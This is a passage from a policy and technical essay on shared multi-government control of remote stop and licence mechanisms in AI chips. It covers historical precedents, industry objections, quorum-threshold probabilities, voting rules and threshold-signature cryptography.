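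Three outsiders who all work for the same investor are independent of the project but not of one another. For chips, there may be no obvious group of insiders, so it makes more sense to limit how many keys any one authority can control than to reserve keys for outsiders.

### Two governments and one missile

States have shared physical control of something dangerous before. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain had 60 American Thor nuclear missiles at air bases in England. British crews operated the missiles, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. A 1958 agreement between the two governments made any launch a joint decision. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. This was a 2-of-2 rule, so either government could veto a launch.

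The Thor arrangement does better on the independence test than the Ronin bridge did. The two officers served in different air forces under different governments, so neither government could obtain the other's key through its own chain of command. But the officers worked in the same place, and the missile and its control equipment came from American suppliers, so Britain had to trust that the lock worked as the United States said.

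This precedent is only a partial guide, for two reasons. First, Britain and the United States were close allies with a common enemy, whereas an international chip scheme would probably include rivals. Second, the British veto covered only those 60 missiles, and the United States had other nuclear weapons that needed no British key. Similarly, a state's veto over chips in the scheme would not extend to chips that a rival had built outside it.

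The comparison also suits stop commands better than licences, because a refusal left the missile on the ground.

### The case against any switch

Even a well-chosen group of key holders may face opposition from people who do not want the switch to exist. The most prominent opponent is Nvidia, whose chips dominate the market. In its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia lists some of the places where its processors work, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and argues that they should never contain a way to disable them remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, the company believes such controls would create security risks, reduce trust in its products and harm the United States. It prefers software features that the user controls.

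Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cites the Clipper chip as a warning in a post described in CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The chip was a 1990s encryption device, backed by the NSA, that gave the US government access to the keys. CSIS says that European and Asian companies responded by marketing alternatives on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, and that American firms lost business.

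In its post, Nvidia objects to "hard-coded, single-point" controls. Requiring a quorum of key holders would address the "single-point" objection, because stealing one key or bribing one official would not be enough. But the circuit that checks the signatures would still be built into every chip, and a flaw in it could let an attacker bypass the key holders. A baseline ruleset might protect the CT scanners, if designers can make one work. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist, since its customers in many countries may not want a chip that foreign governments can turn off.

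That fear has already caused trouble for Nvidia, even though the company says its chips have no such switch. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied those claims. CSIS compares the case to that of the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have all reconsidered or backed away from buying the jet, partly because they worry about American control through its software.

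Even people who want more control over exported chips avoid the idea of a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the US bill, says that the bill's supporters do not want kill switches either, and that the bill forbids them. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism "such as a kill switch", which is different from banning one. Still, the advocates evidently thought that being linked with a kill switch would damage their cause.

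The June 2026 order made these worries more concrete. Reiners thinks European fears of an American kill switch are overblown, both because the order was a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and because Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. Yet when the EU's most senior digital official went to Washington to sign a supply-chain agreement, his first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and he didn't get even an informal promise.

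### Britain's refusal of a national switch

In Britain, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have given a single minister emergency powers to turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly. The amendment came from the Labour MP Alex Sobel and had support from 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that members of the House of Lords had called for similar powers.

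The UK government rejected a call for a national AI kill switch, and the Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). Such a switch would have limited reach. The University of Surrey paper notes that Britain has little frontier AI development of its own, and a minister in London could not order a data centre in Texas to close.

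An international scheme could in principle reach that data centre, so the refusal does not rule out British interest in holding a key. But the British government is unlikely to be the first to share this power with ministers from other countries, because it will not give it to one of its own.

### What a veto offers, and to whom

Supporters of shared control can reply that most of these objections concern a switch that someone else controls. A state with a veto need not trust the other key holders, because they cannot act without its signature. Aarne and Petrie argue that this could attract countries that are militarily strong but falling behind in AI. Such countries might otherwise feel pressure to use their military advantage while they still have it, and a lasting say over how others use AI would give them an alternative.

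Aarne and Petrie support this with a simple model of two rival blocs that can either keep to an agreement or race for dominance. They find that a chance of about 10% that the race ends in catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. In a simplified version, suppose that a bloc values winning the race 1.5 times as highly as today's balance of power, that breaking the agreement first gives it a 75% chance of winning, and that losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Without a risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for staying in. The break-even risk is therefore about 11%, since 1.125 × 0.89 is roughly 1. The result depends on governments believing in a risk of that size, and a bloc that valued winning three times as highly as today's balance of power would need to see a risk of about 56%.

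A veto over stop commands and new restrictions lets a state protect its own chips, but a veto over licences only lets it harm the other holders by blocking theirs.

A key would not have helped in June 2026 either. The American order applied to a company's models, so a European government with a veto over chip shutdowns would still have lost access to them, even if every chip involved had kept working. The veto would also have given it no claim on next year's chips. The University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access directly with one another and run advanced AI on local equipment. A veto over remote commands would make relying on local equipment safer, because somebody abroad could otherwise turn it off.

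The United States would give up the most. It can already restrict other countries' access to chips on its own through export controls. Reiners describes a government that wants its allies to be loyal to American technology while keeping the right to use its technological dominance when convenient. If Washington would not offer the EU even an informal promise of access, it seems unlikely to hand over a veto built into the chips, unless it came to fear other countries' AI projects more than it valued its own freedom to act.

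States without a key get much less from the arrangement. An order aimed at a small country would probably need the consent of major powers with conflicting interests, which rarely agree. This protects the country better than one supplier's goodwill would, but it fails when the powers do agree, perhaps because they all want to keep a newcomer out of advanced AI. Ansari cites work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on the "Compute Desert", countries with so little computing power that they have little prospect of using control over it to influence AI. A thirtieth of a shared key would give such a country a vote within its group, but no veto.

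Some states would look for another supplier. According to the University of Surrey paper, the possibility that the United States might deny access to GPS was enough to make Europe fund its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to associate American chips with built-in enforcement. The key holders could not disable or throttle chips from a supplier outside the scheme, so each country that switched would reduce the computing power the quorum could stop.

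## Setting the threshold

A designer who knows who the key holders are can estimate the probability of the two failures from the first section, seizure and deadlock. The formulas are short, but they assume that key holders fail independently, and the results change a great deal when that assumption is wrong.

### The odds of seizure and deadlock

Suppose each of n key holders has the same probability c of losing control of its key to an attacker. To issue commands alone, the attacker needs at least k keys:

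P(seizure) = Σ<sub>i = k to n</sub> C(n, i) × c<sup>i</sup> × (1 − c)<sup>n − i</sup>

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders from n, and each term in the sum is the probability that exactly i keys fall. Deadlock occurs when fewer than k holders are available to sign. If each is available with probability a:

P(deadlock) = Σ<sub>i = 0 to k − 1</sub> C(n, i) × a<sup>i</sup> × (1 − a)<sup>n − i</sup>

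Take a 5% chance of capture and 90% availability. Under a 3-of-5 rule, there are ten ways for exactly three keys to fall, each with probability 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup>, which gives 0.113%. The chance of losing four or five keys adds 0.003%, for a total of about 0.12%. The same sums for other rules give:

| Rule | Seizure | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Single key | 5% | 10% |
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
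| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities for states, so the inputs are only illustrative, but the pattern is clear. A 3-of-5 rule is much less likely than a single key to be seized or to fail. A 5-of-5 rule is almost impossible to seize but fails two times in five. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 reduces both risks, which raising the threshold alone cannot do, but it requires two more independent holders.

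In a licence scheme, an attacker can also seize control by withholding signatures, which takes n − k + 1 keys. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the attacker needs three keys. The probability of losing at least three is 0.38%, about 600 times the probability of losing five. Under a 5-of-5 rule, any one key is enough, and the probability of losing at least one is 22.6%.

The two columns also cover different spans of time, since capture is a risk over a period, such as a year, while availability matters at every request. A stop command might need signatures once a decade, but a weekly licence needs them 52 times a year. If absences are independent from week to week and nobody can sign late, a 0.86% chance of deadlock each time gives a 36% chance of missing at least one renewal in a year. Allowing several days for replies would lower that figure, by an amount that depends on how quickly the signers respond.

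An available holder may still refuse to sign. If each holder were available 90% of the time and, when available, agreed to a justified command 80% of the time, each would sign with a probability of 72%. The chance of deadlock would then be 14% under 3-of-5, 43% under 4-of-5 and 81% under 5-of-5. For a group of rival states, disagreement could easily be a bigger problem than power cuts and lost keys.

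### Weighing one failure against the other

People who keep bitcoin in a wallet with several keys also have to choose a threshold. Ray and Saraswathi (2025) argue in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* that wallet owners should pick the one with the lowest expected loss from theft and lockout combined, instead of following a convention such as 2-of-3. For chips, the expected loss is the harm from a seizure times its probability, plus the harm from a deadlock times its probability.

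With the figures in the table, going from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5 lowers the risk of seizure by 2.1 percentage points and raises the risk of deadlock by 0.8. That is worthwhile unless a deadlock would be more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a seizure. Going to 4-of-5 lowers the seizure risk by only another 0.11 points and raises the deadlock risk by 7.3, so a seizure would have to be about 65 times as harmful as a deadlock to justify it. This assumes one request for signatures in the period. If the period is a year and the key holders need to act only once a decade, the ratio for 4-of-5 falls to about 6.5.

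Ray and Saraswathi conclude that improvements in security and in usability both justify a higher threshold. The formulas above give the same result for usability but not for security. If the two failures are equally harmful, raising availability from 90% to 99% changes the best rule for five holders from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5. Cutting the chance of capture from 5% to 1%, with availability still at 90%, lowers it to 2-of-5.

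The difference comes from how Ray and Saraswathi define better security. In their model, better security makes a thief's chances fall faster as the threshold rises, so each extra signature adds more protection. If better security instead means a lower chance of capture, the thief's chances are lower at every threshold, and a high threshold adds less. A government that improves its vaults could therefore reasonably require fewer signatures.

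They also treat rules with the same ratio, such as 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, as equivalent, and leave the differences to later research. The differences are large with the probabilities used here. The probability of seizure is 0.7% under 2-of-3 and 0.009% under 4-of-6, and deadlock is also less likely under 4-of-6.

A simple majority is a sensible starting point when holders are about as likely to lose a key as to leak it. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) considers regular keys, each with a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking, and weaker keys that have a 30% chance of loss but never leak. The best rule accepts either a majority of the regular keys or any one of the weaker ones. The example shows that keys with different weaknesses need not count equally, although no government could promise that a key will never leak.

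### When several keys fall together

Suppose that one bloc controls three of the five keys under a 3-of-5 rule. The bloc can authorize a command alone, and the other two holders cannot authorize one without it. If an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over the whole bloc, the probability of seizure is 5%. If the whole bloc is unavailable 10% of the time, the probability of deadlock is 10%. Both probabilities are the same as for a single key, so adding the two outside holders makes no difference.

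A 4-of-5 rule would force the attacker to capture an outsider as well, which lowers the probability of seizure to 0.49%. This is still about 160 times the 0.003% in the table.

Holders in different blocs can share a weakness too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that every holder's key comes from the same faulty random-number generator. The probability of seizure is then 1.1% under a 3-of-5 rule and 1.0% under a 5-of-7 rule. Moving to 5-of-7 triples the chance of deadlock but barely reduces the chance of seizure. Buying the generators from different suppliers would reduce it far more.

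*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) applies the same formulas to the security councils of projects built on Ethereum, the blockchain Buterin co-founded, assuming each member has a 10% chance of "breaking", which means either signing something wrong or failing to sign something right. In a 6-of-8 council, the chance that enough members break to block a good decision is 3.8%, about 1,600 times the 0.002% chance that enough break to force through a bad one.

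Buterin warns that real members are not independent, because they could collude, or the same attacker could coerce or hack them all. Requiring outsiders to hold enough keys to block a decision is meant to reduce this danger, though Buterin calls it far from perfect. The calculation should therefore count members who could fail together as a single unit, and add a separate allowance for any flaw that affects everyone. An estimate such as 0.0006% is of little use if a shared flaw is a thousand times more likely and its probability isn't known to within a factor of ten.

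### Unanimity, with a way to continue

A threshold can also depend on whether the key holders are changing the rules or keeping them. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration (see the first section), every approver must sign new rules, which expire after about three months, but a majority can extend the existing ones. Without a new update or an extension, the chip locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset. The chip's guarantee processor receives the approvers' public keys during assembly, and a clock on the device tracks when each update expires. The earliest versions might last only a month so that developers can fix bugs quickly.

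Unanimity prevents any group of allies from using the rules for its own political ends, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how cautious everyone can be. Suppose five states agree on the probability that some kind of training run will cause a disaster, but would restrict it only once that probability reached 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The restriction would pass at 5% under a 3-of-5 rule, but only at 20% under unanimity. Adding a sixth state to the unanimity rule could raise that figure but not lower it.

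Even if a majority can extend the rules, two of three approvers can refuse to extend them until the third gives in to their demands. If the extension covers every chip, the two would lose their own computing power too, so the threat is most believable from states that use few of the chips or have found a way around the lock. With seven approvers, four would have to refuse.

Letting one approver extend the rules alone would remove the hostage problem, but that approver could then secretly keep its own data centres on the old rules. The chips there would have no way of knowing that a stricter update exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest two protections, besides requiring more signatures:

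- Chips could prove to outsiders which version they are running. A state could still say that some of its chips were lost in transit, and run them in secret.
- Each approver could keep its signing key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. How this would work in detail is still an open research question.

Hostage-taking of this kind already happens in international organisations. *Europe beyond unanimity on security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warns of governments that use "extractive veto strategies" in the European Union, where some decisions need every member's consent. It recommends switching to majority voting through the EU's passerelle clause, but activating that clause requires unanimity. A chip scheme could have the same problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows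 an update to change who approves later updates, but under a unanimity rule, an update that removed the vetoes would need approval from every veto holder.

A milder reform would distinguish refusal from absence. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) reports strong support for unanimity with constructive abstention, under which members who abstain do not block a decision. Similarly, a United Nations Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and a permanent member that abstains does not veto it. If a command needed signatures from only three of the five chip approvers and no explicit veto, the chance of a deadlock caused by absence would fall from 41% to 0.86%.

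A chip cannot easily verify that nobody has vetoed a command, because whoever benefits from the command can stop a veto message from reaching the chip. The chip could instead require every approver to sign either "yes" or "abstain". A reluctant government could then abstain without blocking the command, but a government that was out of contact would still block it. Alternatively, the approvers could appoint an office to certify that no veto arrived before a deadline. The office would need its own key, and could block any command by refusing to certify it.

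### Weighted votes and the demand for a veto

The main alternative to approvers is ordinary k-of-n voting, possibly with some members holding more votes than others. Major states would probably still insist on enough votes to block rules aimed at them. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules, so a veto is the only protection a state controls itself.

Other states may prefer that no state has a veto over stop commands, because a veto would let a government protect a dangerous project in its own data centres. The governments most likely to have such a project are also the ones with the leverage to demand a veto. If the United States and China both had vetoes, the scheme could restrain every state except the two leading AI powers.

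Weighted voting gives the United States a veto over major decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), major policy decisions need 85% of the votes and most routine ones need 50%. The United States has 16.49%, so the other members cannot reach 85% without it. In 2023 the IMF's governors approved an increase in members' core contributions. Two years later it had still not taken effect, because it needed US participation and Congress had not authorised the American share. A government that holds a key may likewise need its legislature's approval before it can sign.

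A member's share of the votes is a poor measure of its influence. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, measures the voting power of IMF members with the Banzhaf index. For each member, the index counts the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left. The member's power is its share of the total count across all members.

With a 50% threshold, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of the votes. With an 85% threshold it has only 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, because winning coalitions have so few votes to spare that losing any large member usually defeats them. Yet of the four, only the United States can block a decision alone, so a designer should check for vetoes separately from the index. Petróczy finds that members' shares of power are closest to their shares of the votes at a threshold of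 58% or 60%, though at 60% only about a fifth of all possible coalitions can pass a decision.

Small members can end up with no influence at all. In the 1950s, Luxembourg had one vote in the council of what later became the European Union. The other members' votes were all even numbers, and so was the threshold, so Luxembourg's vote could never change a result. The same thing can happen with chip keys. Suppose states A and B have four votes each, C has three, and a group of small states, D, has one:

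| Votes required (out of 12) | Smallest groups that can issue a command | D's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Any two of A, B and C | None |
| 8 | A and B, or C and D together with either A or B | Some |
| 9 | A and B together with either C or D | The same as C's |
| 10 or 11 | A, B and C | None |

D's share of the votes never changes, but D gains influence when the threshold is eight votes, has as much as C at nine, and has none at ten. A and B have vetoes at nine votes but not at eight. States that negotiate their votes first and leave the threshold to engineers could get a very different arrangement from the one they thought they had agreed to.

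One compromise is a double majority, which some researchers in Petróczy's review recommend for the IMF. A command would need the support of most members and most of the weighted votes, so neither a few large states nor many small ones could act alone.

Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that every major voting system is unsatisfactory, mainly because of the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that is efficient and protects members' interests. They suggest quadratic voting, where the cost of voting on an issue rises with the square of the number of votes cast, so two votes cost four times as much as one. This lets members spend more on the decisions that matter most to them, but Posner and Sykes concede that it may be too unusual to adopt soon. It would also suit a long negotiation better than an emergency.

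### A different threshold for each command

Different commands call for different thresholds. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a preset range. This has some historical support. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that early international bodies generally required unanimity, out of respect for sovereignty. But in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, states accepted majority voting in technical unions, partly because those unions had narrow powers. States may similarly give up a veto over minor adjustments sooner than a veto over shutdowns.

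For each command, the designer can start by choosing s, the fewest independent holders who should be able to issue it, and b, the fewest who should be able to block it. The threshold k must then lie between s and n + 1 − b, where n is the number of holders. Suppose a stop command should need at least five signatures, and no two states should be able to prevent it. With seven holders, s is 5 and b is 3, so k must be exactly 5. With five holders, k would have to be at least 5 and at most 3, which is impossible. The designer would need to find more independent holders or make the command less powerful so that fewer signatures are acceptable, for example by letting it expire quickly, as temporary measures with a low threshold do.

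For seven independent holders, with the same probabilities of capture and availability as before, a plausible set of thresholds is:

| Command | Threshold | Seizure | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a short licence | 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| Extend the current rules | 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Adjust a rule within fixed limits | 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Stop one data centre | 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
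| Introduce new rules | 6-of-7 | 0.00001% | 15% |
| Replace a key holder or change a threshold | 6-of-7 | 0.00001% | 15% |

Licences have the lowest threshold so that chips stop only if five states refuse. However, any three states can then license a project that the other four consider dangerous. A 15% chance of deadlock is tolerable for new rules because the old ones stay in force and the holders can try again the following week.

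The designer also has to check the thresholds against one another. If the thresholds for two contradictory commands add up to n or less, two groups with no members in common can issue both. With seven states, if stopping a data centre took four signatures and renewing its licence took three, four states could order it to stop while the other three renewed the licence. If stopping it took five signatures, the states could issue both commands only if at least one of them signed both, which the others could treat as proof of bad faith.

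A command with a low threshold must not have an effect that a higher threshold is supposed to prevent. If the fixed limits on adjustments let four states reduce the largest permitted computation to almost nothing, those states could use an adjustment to shut down AI development. The power to change key holders and thresholds needs the most protection, because a group that could rewrite the list of keys could remove its opponents and then issue any command.

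If all seven holders had to sign and one holder's key were destroyed, the other six could not authorise a replacement. Any other command that needed all seven signatures would also be impossible for as long as the chips lasted. A 6-of-7 rule tolerates the loss of one key, provided the holders replace it before they lose a second.

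## Choosing the signature scheme

With a multisignature, a chip enforces a 5-of-7 rule by storing seven public keys and accepting a command only if it carries valid signatures for at least five of them. The flexHEG pseudocode for firmware updates works this way. With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key and checks one signature, which at least five of the seven holders must cooperate to produce. Both schemes stop four holders from acting alone, but a threshold signature can hide who signed and is much harder to make safe against quantum computers.

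### Splitting a key into shares

Threshold signatures grew out of secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Shamir's method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders, A, B and C, should be able to recover it. The arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and wraps round at 11, much as a clock wraps round at 12. (A real scheme replaces 11 with a prime number more than 70 digits long.) A dealer picks a random slope, here 6, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 6x. Each holder receives one point on the line:

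- A receives f(1) = 13, which wraps round to 2.
- B receives f(2) = 19, which wraps round to 8.
- C receives f(3) = 25, which wraps round to 3.

Two holders recover the secret by calculating the height of the line at x = 0. For example, A and C multiply A's share, 2, by 3/(3 − 1) and C's share, 3, by 1/(1 − 3), then add the results. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so 3/2 is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14 wraps round to 3, and 1/(−2) is 5. The sum is 7 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 29, which wraps round to the secret, 7.

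A's share alone reveals nothing about the secret. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would have given A a share of 2, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. For a k-of-n rule, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

Splitting a key into shares protects it in storage but not in use. If the holders recombined the shares each time they signed a command, one computer would briefly contain the whole key. Anyone who controlled that computer could copy the key and sign commands without the quorum from then on. A dealer who creates the shares also has the whole key at the start, but the holders can avoid needing a dealer by generating their shares jointly.

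### Signing without rebuilding the key

FROST is a protocol for signing with key shares that never leave their holders' machines. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol*, also known as RFC 9591. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a common type that is easy for several signers to produce together because they only have to add up their contributions, as Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pebble*.

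The same small numbers can show how it works. The public key is 2 raised to the power of the secret, with the result wrapping round at 23. Since 2<sup>7</sup> is 128, the public key is 13. Anyone could find the 7 by trial here, but at real sizes no ordinary computer could. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system, so the exponents still wrap round at 11. Suppose A and C want to sign a command:

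1. **Commitments.** Each signer picks two nonces and publishes 2 raised to the power of each. A picks 3 and 5, and publishes 8 and 9. C picks 1 and 4, and publishes 2 and 16.
2. **Binding.** Everyone hashes the command together with the list of commitments to get a multiplier for each signer, say 2 for A and 6 for C. A's combined nonce is 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, which wraps round to 2. C's is 1 + 6 × 4 = 25, which wraps round to 3. Anyone can calculate the group's commitment from the published numbers alone: 8 × 9<sup>2</sup> × 2 × 16<sup>6</sup>, which wraps round to 9.
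3. **Challenge.** Everyone hashes the group's commitment, the public key and the command. Suppose the result is 8.
4. **Signature shares.** Each signer multiplies the challenge, its key share and its number from the recovery formula (7 for A, 5 for C), then adds its combined nonce. A gets 2 + 8 × 7 × 2 = 114, which wraps round to 4. C gets 3 + 8 × 5 × 3 = 123, which wraps round to 2.
5. **Combination.** A coordinator adds the two signature shares to get 6. The signature consists of the group's commitment and this sum: 9 and 6.
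6. **Verification.** The chip checks that 2<sup>6</sup> equals 9 × 13<sup>8</sup>. Both wrap round to 18, so the signature is valid.

The chip runs an ordinary Schnorr check against one public key, and nobody has calculated the 7. The coordinator never holds a secret, so a dishonest coordinator can delay a command but cannot forge one.

The signers exchange messages twice, first their commitments and then their signature shares. They can prepare the commitments before anyone has written the command. The multipliers tie each signature share to one command and one group of signers. Without them, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the shares into a signature on a command that nobody had approved. A signer must never reuse its nonces, because three signature shares made with the same pair of nonces would reveal its key share. A government could reuse nonces by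 accident if it restored its signing device from an old backup.

### What changes for the chip and the key holders

For a 5-of-7 rule with Schnorr signatures, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public see who signed? | Yes | No, unless the scheme adds a way to trace signers |
| What the chip stores | Seven public keys, or one fingerprint of the whole list | One public key |
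| What the chip checks | Five signatures | One signature |
| Size of the signatures | 320 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Replacing a key holder | The chip needs a new list | The holders issue new shares, and the chip stays the same |
| Effect of one disruptive signer | None, if five others sign | The attempt fails and the group has to start again |

A multisignature needs only modest extra circuitry because the chip can check five signatures one after another on the same circuit, though this takes longer. To avoid storing a long list of keys, the chip can keep a 256-bit fingerprint of the list and receive the full list with each command.

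A bigger difference is that a chip checking a multisignature counts the five signatures itself. With a threshold signature, the requirement for five signers depends on how the holders split the key, which the chip cannot confirm. Boneh and Komlo explain in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* that the usual threshold signature conceals both the signers and the threshold. This suits a company that does not want attackers to know how many of its servers they must break into, but it suits rival states much less well. Five holders could pool their shares once, rebuild the key and give it to one member of the group, who could then sign commands alone that look exactly like the earlier ones.

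A multisignature also makes it simpler to use different thresholds for different commands. The thresholds suggested earlier for seven holders ranged from three signatures for a short licence to six for new rules. A chip could enforce all of them with one list of keys and a required number of signatures for each command. With threshold signatures, it would need a separate public key for each of the four thresholds, and every holder would have to guard four shares.

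Threshold signatures handle membership changes better. If a state leaves the scheme, the others can issue new shares of the same key without sending anything to the chips. With multisignatures, every chip needs a new list of authorized keys, and an owner who prefers the old list can block the update. If the list is built into the chip's permanent circuitry, nobody can change it.

Disruption matters more when the holders are rivals than when they belong to one company. A FROST session needs the same five signers from start to finish. The coordinator can identify a signer who sends a wrong signature share by checking each share against its holder's public value. If two of the seven holders send wrong shares, the group needs at most three attempts, because each failure identifies at least one of them. A holder who commits and then goes silent is harder to handle, since the cause might be a bad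 connection. The coordinator could run sessions for all 21 possible groups of five at once, with fresh nonces for each. With a multisignature, it can use the first five valid signatures to arrive.

### Finding out who signed

States will often want to know who signed a command. For example, if a holder signs two contradictory commands, the others can prove its bad faith only if they can identify it as the signer.

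Adding a list of signers to the command before signing it would not reliably show who signed, as Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) explain in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*. The threshold signature proves only that enough holders approved the message, so five states could frame five others by naming them in the message they sign.

Boneh and Komlo offer a compromise called TAPS, in which the public cannot see who signed but anyone with a secret tracing key can. In outline, the signers produce a signature that identifies them, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted contents are a valid signature from enough holders. The chip checks the proof. If a dispute arises, whoever has the tracing key can decrypt the signature. The holders could divide the tracing key among themselves, so that no state could identify the other signers alone.

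Secrecy of this kind might make a small state more willing to help stop a powerful neighbour's chips, but it makes signatures more complicated to check. With seven holders, the simpler of the two practical versions would produce signatures of about one kilobyte, and its verification work grows with the number of holders. Both versions also build on Schnorr signatures, which a large quantum computer could break.

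A plain multisignature identifies its signers, but a thief who steals a holder's private key can sign as that holder until the chip's list changes. Boneh and colleagues try to fix this with two levels of keys. The holders share one permanent group key, and the chip stores its public half for life. At the start of each period, the holders use the group key to sign a fresh set of keys that identify individual signers. They sign commands with those keys, so outsiders can still see who signed.

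But all the holders must take part in signing each new set of keys, so one absent government could block it. If fewer holders were enough, some could approve a false set and frame the rest. The chip would also need a reliable clock to reject keys from earlier periods.

A simple procedure could give threshold signatures much of the accountability of separate signatures. Before releasing its share of the threshold signature, each holder would require an ordinary signature on the same command from every other participant and publish those signatures. One honest participant is enough to create this record of who approved the command, but if all five conspire, they can skip the procedure and the chip will still accept the command.

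### Why quantum computers affect the choice now

FROST keeps the private key from existing in one place, but a large enough quantum computer could calculate it from the public key. An attacker with such a computer would not need to capture any key holders. *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) notes that this danger applies to today's common elliptic-curve signatures, ECDSA and EdDSA. Using several keys would not help much, since the attacker could repeat the calculation for each.

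No publicly known quantum computer can do this yet, but AI chips with remote controls are also years from wide use, and they would stay in service for some years after that. A website can change its signature scheme with a software update, but Petrie's security blocks have a permanent public key and circuit for checking signatures, so their designers have to guess which signatures will still be secure at the end of the chip's life.

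The leading candidate is ML-DSA, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its security depends on problems that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. These problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in more than a thousand dimensions. Silence Laboratories, a company that works on threshold signing, lists the smallest ML-DSA signature at 2,420 bytes, about 38 times the size of a Schnorr signature, so five ML-DSA signatures take up 12.1 kilobytes.

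Signature size is trivial for a stop command but not for licences. If each of a chip's 1,000 security blocks needed its own licence, one renewal would take 2.4 megabytes with a threshold signature and 12.1 megabytes with five separate signatures, unless one signature could cover a whole batch of licences. Space on the chip is also a problem. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so storing one ML-DSA signature would take about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times as many as Petrie allows for a whole block. A block could perhaps read the signature in pieces, or many blocks could share one checking circuit, though sharing would give up some of the redundancy that makes the design hard to attack.

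### Sharing an ML-DSA key

ML-DSA was designed for a single signer, who produces a candidate signature and discards it if its numbers are too large, because publishing it could leak information about the private key. This typically takes four or five tries. A group has to make the same decision without revealing the rejected candidates, even to one another. The numbers in the finished signature must also be small, which is difficult when it is the sum of contributions from many signers.

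*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme called Mithril that avoids these problems for small groups. Mithril creates a random piece of the key for each blocking coalition and gives it to every member of that coalition, instead of using Shamir's method. Under a 2-of-3 rule the coalitions are AB, AC and BC, so there are three pieces and each holder has two. Any two holders together have all three pieces, but a single holder always lacks one. The key is the sum of the pieces, which keeps the numbers small. But the number of pieces grows quickly, from 3 under a 2-of-3 rule to 20 under 4-of-6 and 35 under 5-of-7.

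Each signing attempt takes three rounds of messages and succeeds at least half the time, so a signature takes about six rounds on average. In tests over the internet, one attempt took 27 milliseconds with two signers in Taipei and Seoul, and 751 milliseconds with four signers spread across Taipei, Virginia and London. With six holders, the recommended limit, each signer sends at most 525 kilobytes per attempt. That maximum rises to about 6 megabytes with seven holders and about 70 megabytes with eight. Six megabytes would be too much for a busy payment network but easily manageable for governments that sign a few stop commands a year.

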